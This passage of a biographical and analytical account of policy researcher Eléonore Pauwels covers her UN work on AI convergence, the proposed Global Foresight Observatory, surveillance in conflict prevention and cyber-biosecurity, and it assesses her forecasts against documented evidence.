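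Pauwels predicted that such systems would join up and become able to steer people's behaviour. The *UN Chronicle* article moves between fact and prediction without much warning. For example, it correctly states that the start-ups Neuralink and Kernel "are working on" brain-computer interfaces, devices that link a brain to a computer, then predicts that these "will read people's mental processes". Pauwels was more careful about China than in her October article, where she claimed that Alibaba and Tencent "have deployed" millions of cameras with facial recognition. In the later article she mentioned only Alibaba and wrote that it "is deploying" them.

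Her second worry was that deepfakes, realistic forged recordings made with AI, would erode trust. She imagined one video, released on the eve of an election, that showed an official laundering money, and another that warned of a nonexistent epidemic. She wrote that misuse was "already happening at a low level", and predicted that forgeries could set off a conflict between states. But the most serious case in the October article, the hate speech against Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar, spread through Facebook posts. That case is good evidence that false or hateful messages can contribute to violence, but it doesn't show that they have to be convincing forgeries to do so.

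Pauwels used "cyber-colonization" to mean that a powerful state could collect data about another country's people and ecosystems and use AI and biotechnology to understand, and perhaps control, them. She considered this "increasingly likely", but neither article gives a case of it. Most of her examples of surveillance concern governments watching their own citizens or companies watching their customers and workers. The closest precedent in her earlier work is the Chinese investment in American genetic and health companies, where the evidence pointed to commercial advantage. Control over a foreign population is a much larger claim, and the articles do not explain how a government would get from commercial advantage to that kind of control.

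"Atomized responsibility" is her term for the spread of moral responsibility for AI from states to developers, users and hackers. She gave no example, but her scenario of a forged election video would fit. One person writes the software, another makes the video, and a third might break into a politician's account to post it. This is awkward for the UN because its treaties bind governments. Pauwels and Dunlap made a similar point about the Biological Weapons Convention in 2017. Governments still have considerable power over private actors, as Germany showed when it banned the doll.

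Pauwels wanted the UN to act as a broker between tech-leaders and tech-takers. Its tasks would include foresight, negotiating norms and monitoring standards. She saw the main difficulty as resistance from companies, which might see little value in sharing control of profitable, proprietary technology, and from powerful states, which might prefer their own rules, especially for military uses.

On 3 December 2018, she presented the argument to UN political officers at a seminar hosted by the Department of Political Affairs. According to the UN notice, she warned of attacks on supply chains and of hackers who might use AI to release pathogens or toxins.

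### *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*

Her largest work at the centre was a 76-page report, *The new geopolitics of converging risks* (Pauwels, 2019). The UN library dates it to 29 April 2019, while the United Nations University's page gives 3 January. April is more plausible, because Pauwels was still calling it new in May.

The report has four parts: an analysis of trends, a set of scenarios, principles for responsible innovation, and a proposal for a foresight body. Pauwels uses "AI convergence" to mean the combination of AI with fields such as biotechnology, cyber tools, robotics, 3D printing and affective computing (software that analyses and responds to emotions). Convergence makes each technology more capable, while the tools are spreading from governments to companies, small groups and individuals. She argued that these two trends together leave the UN with few ways to anticipate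 the risks.

She illustrated the danger in an article presenting the report, the World Economic Forum's *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli* (2019). It depends heavily on "data-poisoning", which she defined broadly as manipulating data in order to deceive. Her scenario has four steps:

1. Attackers corrupt the software that runs automated biotechnology production, and the altered instructions contaminate stocks of antibiotics, vaccines or cell therapies.
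2. They use a cloud laboratory to turn *E. coli* bacteria into a strain that resists several drugs.
3. They fit ordinary drones with sprayers and spread the bacteria on farms or in water systems.
4. They flood social media with warnings about contaminated antibiotics, which causes fear and confusion among the people affected.

Pauwels expected the worst damage to be the loss of trust in hospitals, laboratories, food supplies and government.

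Several of the parts existed. Researchers had just built malware that added false tumours to hospital scans and fooled skilled doctors. Cloud laboratories offered up to 50 types of experiment, and farmers were spraying insecticide from drones. The second step is the weakest, because remote access to a laboratory does not give an attacker the knowledge to design a dangerous organism or a way to get it out of the building unnoticed. Pauwels gave no example of anyone doing this, and her 2017 paper with Dunlap had acknowledged that rebuilding a virus required experienced people.

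She called the scenario "likely", which is hard to defend. If each step had an even chance of success, all four would succeed about once in sixteen attempts. The last step could do harm alone, though, without a laboratory or drone. In India in the summer of 2018, false messages about child abduction led to more than 30 deaths.

The scenario is more useful as foresight than as a prediction. Separate authorities usually oversee drug production, laboratories, drones and social media, and each might notice only its own part of such an attack. Pauwels therefore argued for studying the technologies together, and her argument doesn't depend on this particular attack being probable.

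The report sets out principles for how multilateral bodies and their partners should deploy new technology responsibly. Think UN's *The UN and Prevention in the Era of AI* (2019), a blog summary with long quotations, outlines Pauwels's advice. She wanted the UN Charter and "a diversity of values and life experiences" to shape technological progress. She thought governments and companies should practise "inclusive foresight", which involves poorer countries and the people a technology affects.

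She expected the poorer countries of the Global South, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, to be the first targets of digital attacks and "data-predation". She proposed partnerships in which richer and poorer countries would exchange data, talent, technology and security practices. The idea is reasonable, but data could still flow from poorer countries to richer ones, as in cyber-colonization. Whether a partnership protected a poorer country would depend largely on who controlled the data afterwards and what that country got in return.

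Pauwels also feared that large groups of people could come to feel "useless and irrelevant" as work changed, and she called for a new social contract. The suggestions Think UN reports, such as investing in networks of social cohesion, are very general. The tone is darker than in her conversation with Ashraf a year earlier, when she emphasised that AI could automate tasks and still leave human creativity at the centre.

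### The Global Foresight Observatory

The report's main proposal was a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. A strategic foresight team inside the UN would convene its members, "key public and private sector stakeholders", and apply a shared method. In her summary on the university's website, Pauwels wrote that the Observatory would write scenarios for the UN, identify and involve the relevant groups for each combination of technologies, and develop ways to use technology for prevention. She did not name members or specify a budget or powers in the summary.

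The reluctance of states and companies, which she had observed herself, is a serious problem for this plan. The Secretary-General's strategy had already acknowledged that many companies and some governments did not see the UN as an obvious partner on technology. Some might take part because an advisory body would be easier to join than one that made rules. But even with the right members, the Observatory could get little of the information it needed, because realistic scenarios require knowledge of unreleased products, security failures and military programmes, which companies and governments have the strongest reasons to keep secret.

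The plan looks more workable for threats its members share. A hospital company gains from hearing about an attack on a competitor, much as biotechnology companies would have gained from the "cyber CDC" that Pauwels and Vidyarthi proposed in 2016. An Observatory that started with attacks on medical data would probably have had a better chance of succeeding than one that also had to cover military AI.

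There is no public sign that the UN ever built it. In June 2020, the World Economic Forum's *What's needed to prevent cyberbiosecurity threats and protect vulnerable countries* still suggested that a panel of government, business and technology leaders "could be convened" to study AI, cyber and biological risks together. A UN body was probably not doing this work already.

The UN later expanded its foresight work. Its Futures Lab wrote scenarios for the *UN Global Risk Report*, and its Department of Economic and Social Affairs has helped develop a tool that uses AI to scan for emerging issues. These projects share a method with Pauwels's proposal, but they cover global risks in general, and nothing connects them to her report. The Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, run by the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, is a separate project despite its similar name.

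A closer comparison is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* traces it to an advisory body the Secretary-General created in 2023 and to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. The article's author, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, also works at UNU-CPR, so a careless researcher could easily credit Pauwels with Fournier-Tombs's work on the panel.

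| | Proposed Observatory (2019) | Scientific panel (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Public and private sector stakeholders | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Subject | AI combined with other technologies | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Main product | Scenarios and strategies for prevention | Annual assessment of existing research |
| Status | No sign that it was built | First findings presented in July 2026 |

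The panel depends less on the cooperation of companies because it reviews existing research and its members do not represent their employers. This also limits it, since companies keep much of what matters about new AI systems private. Governments received its preliminary report at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the panel warned in the report that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities.

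The idea of such a panel predates Pauwels's report. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed one in March 2018, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, and France and Canada announced plans for it that December. Later that month, Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argued for the panel on Pauwels's own platform. There is no evidence that her report influenced the panel of 2025.

Her forecast of resistance was partly right. In *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*, Kara (2025) described open tension at the General Assembly between supporters and sceptics of centralised AI governance. The states nevertheless agreed to create the panel in a non-binding resolution.

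## Senior fellow at the Global Center on Cooperative Security, and advisory roles

After her fellowship at the United Nations University ended in 2019, Pauwels began writing for the Global Center on Cooperative Security. This non-profit institute does research and training on terrorism and violent extremism, including how governments can respond without violating human rights. She had published a policy brief there by autumn 2020.

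It is unclear when she became a Senior Fellow. The earliest dated document that calls her one is a paper she published in May 2021. An undated biography from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, lists the Global Center among the organisations to which she "provides expertise" but does not call her a fellow, so she may have started as an outside author. She spoke as a Senior Fellow on a panel in October 2021, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Centering Cyber Biosecurity* (2021). The Global Center's profile of her still used that title in April 2026 but did not indicate whether the post was salaried.

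### Surveillance for conflict prevention

The 2020 brief, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention* (Pauwels 2020), examines what would follow if the UN used commercial surveillance tools to help prevent violence and conflict. Its cover is dated September 2020, while the Global Center's web page gives October. "Data capture" here means collecting information about people from cameras, phones, social media and identity databases. Software searches the data for signs of coming violence, such as a rise in online hate speech or a sudden movement of refugees. Parts of the UN already had more information than their staff could sift through, and Pauwels expected this to make automated analysis tempting.

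Pauwels wrote that software for reading emotions from faces and voices "lacks scientific validity", although companies were already developing uses for it in recruitment and policing. She also warned of false positives, where a system predicts violence that does not happen, but gave no figures. Suppose violence breaks out in 10 of 1,000 districts in a month, and a system detects 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the peaceful districts. It would issue about 59 warnings, and about 50 of them would be false. Pauwels feared that officials would trust such warnings anyway, because people tend to stop questioning automated advice.

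Her best evidence of harm came from Syria and did not involve AI. Aid agencies gave the UN the locations of hospitals and other civilian sites, and the UN passed these locations to the warring parties so that the sites would be spared. In 2019, six attacks in north-west Syria targeted sites or aid movements on these lists. This does not prove that the attackers chose their targets from the lists, but the UN's humanitarian chief told the Security Council that the system was not protecting people effectively. In Greece, medical staff were so worried that the Syrian military would steal refugees' records that they treated patients without collecting any personal data.

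Pauwels proposed a "theory of harm", a shared method for weighing the benefits of these tools against the harm they could do to civilian security and human rights. Human rights assessments would cover a system from its design to its use, and people it harmed would have a way to complain. She also wrote that the UN should deploy dual-use technologies only when it could demonstrate that they complied with human rights. This is a stricter test than weighing benefits against harm, and Pauwels uses both in the brief without choosing between them. Officials weighing lives against privacy might accept some intrusion from a system that gave early warning of a massacre, but under the stricter test the UN could not deploy it until it had shown that the system complied.

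*Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (2023), from her former employer, the United Nations University, cites the brief when describing the UN's existing tools. Like the brief, it calls for new tools to be approved before wider use.

In *Safeguarding Against the Misuse and Abuse of Artificial Intelligence* (Pauwels 2022), Pauwels turned to counterterrorism. A 2017 Security Council resolution requires states to collect biometric data to identify terrorists, in compliance with human rights law. She feared that states would also use the data for repression and racial profiling, and that identity systems would exclude people. In Kenya, at least five million people had reportedly been unable to get the documents they needed for a biometric identity card, and the system was especially burdensome for minorities. She wrote that an October 2021 ruling had found the programme unconstitutional,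 but according to the headline of the article she cited, it was illegal until the government completed a data protection assessment.

Pauwels wrote that there was no evidence that any terrorists had carried out a large-scale attack using AI, but she saw no reason to think they would ignore the technology.

### Cyber-biosecurity

Her other main subject in these years was cyber-biosecurity. Pauwels and Vidyarthi described the problem in their brief on the biotechnology industry two years before Randall Murch and colleagues introduced the term in 2018. A later journal article, *Cyberbiosecurity*, cites the pair's 2017 brief on genetic data.

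She set out her argument most fully in *Cyber-biosecurity* (Pauwels 2021), published that May by the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) in Helsinki. The centre helps its member states, the EU and NATO prepare for hybrid threats, which are hostile actions that combine methods such as cyberattacks and disinformation, usually short of open war. Pauwels argued that tampering with biological data is a hybrid threat because it is hard to detect, hard to trace and damaging to public trust.

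Her main concern was adversarial AI attacks, in which someone deliberately manipulates an AI system's data or inputs so that it gives wrong results. If someone corrupts a diagnostic system's training data, the system may learn a false pattern and repeat the mistake with many patients. A well-trained system can also fail if someone alters the scan or record it is examining.

Pauwels described three areas where this could do harm:

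- **Medicine and research.** Altered scans or genetic records could lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis, and researchers could base treatments on false results.
- **Production.** Many laboratories and factories rely on automated instructions and connected sensors. False readings could spoil vaccines, antibiotics or cancer therapies.
- **Biosecurity screening.** Companies that make DNA to order use software to recognise dangerous sequences. Corrupted reference data could make that software unreliable.

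As in her 2019 scenario, Pauwels expected the worst damage to be to public trust. This is plausible, since a hospital that finds one altered scan has to wonder about the rest, and patients may then doubt records that nobody has touched. But she cited no survey or real case showing that tampering had this effect.

She also wrote that hacks "have already resulted in" the manipulation of cancer scans and DNA sequences, but the examples she gave were research demonstrations rather than attacks on patients. Malware built at Ben-Gurion University put false tumours into hospital scans and caused a misdiagnosis rate above 90 per cent. Harvard researchers showed that changing a few pixels could corrupt the diagnosis of a skin cancer image. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States found a weakness in genetic analysis software that could have let an intruder alter a patient's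 DNA data.

Her example of real hostile activity was a phishing campaign that IBM exposed in December 2020, which targeted organisations that keep COVID-19 vaccines cold during transport. The attackers were trying to steal log-in details, and Pauwels only suggested that they might have wanted to alter delivery information. She also wrote that adversarial attacks do not require outstanding technical skill. That may be true of altering an image in a laboratory, but a real attacker would first have to get into a hospital's network and find the right file.

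Pauwels recommended that policymakers and technologists use foresight to work out what "dual use" means when AI, cyber tools and biology combine, and then look for weaknesses together. Older controls on biological weapons restrict access to equipment, materials and listed organisms, so they can miss an attack on data. She therefore wanted new standards for authenticating and verifying data. A digital signature, for example, would let a laboratory check that a genome file had not changed since the sequencing company signed it, although it would not reveal an error made before signing. Her proposals are general, partly because Hybrid CoE's Strategic Analysis papers "do not offer direct recommendations".

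Pauwels returned to the subject in *AI x Biotech: Its Cybersecurity Implications*, a report for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. The foundation's page for the report is undated but lists her as a senior fellow, so the report is probably from 2021 or later. The report covers targeted data breaches, adversarial AI and the manipulation of biomedical research. "This isn't science fiction—it's unfolding now," Pauwels warned. Data breaches were happening, but most of her 2021 evidence for the other two threats came from experiments.

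She also observed that the United States and Germany increasingly regard the bioeconomy as an extension of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The bioeconomy comprises the laboratories, companies, data and supply chains that produce goods and medicines from biology. In the Hybrid CoE paper, she had called its digital infrastructure "a global public good", while also worrying about national sovereignty. These aims can conflict because researchers benefit from sharing genetic data across borders, but a government that treats the data as a national security asset has a reason to restrict access.

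### Corrupted data and engineered pathogens

A more common worry is that AI will help people design or make pathogens. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former American politicians and officials, held a meeting on cyber-biosecurity in 2021 and by 2026 was planning one on AI and biological weapons. *Pandora's prompt*, the Atlantic Council's programme for the planned meeting, lists a first panel on where AI systems might help someone get from malicious intent to a weapon. In Germany, *KIxBio* (König, 2026) summarised for parliament the risks that AI and biotechnology pose for the spread of biological weapons.

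Pauwels had warned of this danger in the Hybrid CoE paper, writing that automated laboratories could produce toxins or make bacteria resistant to several drugs. But she gave more space to attacks on legitimate medicine and research, which can do harm without anyone making a pathogen.

There is good evidence that AI can do some of the relevant biology. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, describes models that predict the effects of genetic mutations, which is useful for understanding disease. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some orders for the DNA passed companies' screening software. The software's suppliers then updated it. It is less certain how much such tools would help a beginner, who would still have to make the organism and get it to work. Pauwels said in 2022 that terrorists had not used AI in a large attack,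 but AI has improved so much since then that her statement offers little reassurance now.

The best evidence on corrupted data concerns weak defences. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the World Economic Forum (2025) that factories for vaccines and drugs against biological threats, and databases for tracking disease, are often online "but not hardened against hacking". Criminals have also stolen medical records and held hospital data for ransom. But Pauwels's papers do not include a confirmed case in which someone used AI to secretly alter medical or genetic data and harmed patients. Such an attack might go unnoticed, so the lack of a case does not show that it has never happened, but it does make her claim difficult to test.

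The possible scale of harm also differs. A hospital can often restore altered records from a backup, while a contagious pathogen can spread to people far from the original attack. Engineered pathogens could therefore deserve more attention even if data tampering is more likely. The two dangers are also connected, since corrupted screening software could let through an order for dangerous DNA, and this is probably the strongest reason to take Pauwels's concern seriously alongside the more familiar one.

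UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that diplomats had paid limited attention to her subject, cyber-biosecurity, under the Biological Weapons Convention and only "tangential" attention in UN talks on digital security. Specialists are more interested in the wider subject of converging technologies, which was the focus of a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarised the workshop in *Biosecurity 2026*.

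A paper for the June 2025 conference of the British International Studies Association criticised cyber-biosecurity research for relying on futuristic scenarios and treating them as apolitical technical problems. The first criticism applies to some of Pauwels's work, including her 2019 scenario of contaminated medicines and drones. The second applies less to her work because she wrote about rivalry between states, corporate power and the vulnerability of poorer countries.

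### Advisory roles and testimony

Pauwels's biographies list many advisory roles, but independent records confirm only some of them. The best documented is her appearance at a 2019 Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva. The United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) names her as one of three independent experts whom the chair invited as "Guests of the Meeting". BWPP's *MX report 4* (2019), an independent daily account, confirms that she spoke on the opening morning, 31 July, and gives her subject as the interface between biosciences and cybertechnologies. Speakers from the chemical weapons watchdog and the World Health Organization followed her, and the three talks and the detailed questions after them took up most of the morning.

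The Social Science Research Council's undated biography, *Eléonore Pauwels*, calls this "testimony", which sounds more formal than an invited presentation. Many states at the meeting supported a regular review of science and technology under the convention, an idea close to the foresight Pauwels recommends, but they had been discussing it since 2011, so there is no reason to credit her with it.

Pauwels's slides for the talk, *Cyber-AI-Bio Convergence*, list her as Director of the Anticipatory Intelligence Lab, although her 2018 Bio Summit biography had already listed that as a past position. The UN report uses the title "Dr." for her, but neither the Global Center's profile nor the Social Science Research Council's biography mentions a doctorate.

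Her testimony to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2021 is harder to confirm. The Social Science Research Council's biography lists it, and the likely occasion is *Biologia et Machina*, the commission's virtual meeting on cyber-biosecurity, recorded on 15 June and released on 22 June. In its press release, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2021) named two speakers, Jason Matheny of the White House and Susan Duncan of Virginia Tech, but referred readers elsewhere for the full list. Her participation is plausible, since she had just published the Hybrid CoE paper. The commission is privately funded and has no official powers, although the biography includes it among "U.S. and international authorities".

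The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's biography goes further, saying that she "regularly testifies" before US and European authorities, including the State Department, the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Intelligence Council. It gives no dates or subjects. Her documented appearance at the State Department, in 2013, was a talk with slides, so "testifies" may often mean "gave a presentation".

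Her biographies are similarly vague about her expert work for international organisations. The Global Center's profile and several others mention the World Bank and the UN, but only the Social Science Research Council's version mentions the Council of Europe. Records exist of her UN work, including her university fellowship, her 2018 seminar for political officers and her Geneva presentation. The only evidence of her work for the World Bank and the Council of Europe is in her biographies, which do not name a project, date or contract, so it could have been anything from a single consultation to years of advice.

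Pauwels's best-attested named role is membership of the scientific committee of ARRIGE, an international association for responsible research and innovation in genome editing. Biographies from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation and the Social Science Research Council both list it, without dates. The role fits her earlier work on SYNENERGENE and CRISPR, but the two biographies probably draw on the same text, so they should not be counted as independent confirmation.

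Accounts of her career also list her as an expert with the AI Initiative at Harvard Kennedy School, an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems run by the engineering association IEEE, and the World Economic Forum. None of these roles appears in her biographies from the Global Center, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation or the Social Science Research Council. A link with the AI Initiative is plausible because Nicolas Miailhe, who helped to found it, wrote for her UN platform in 2018. The IEEE initiative involved several hundred volunteers, so she could have taken part without holding a senior position. The World Economic Forum published several of her articles between 2018 and 2020, but this does not confirm that she held a formal advisory post.
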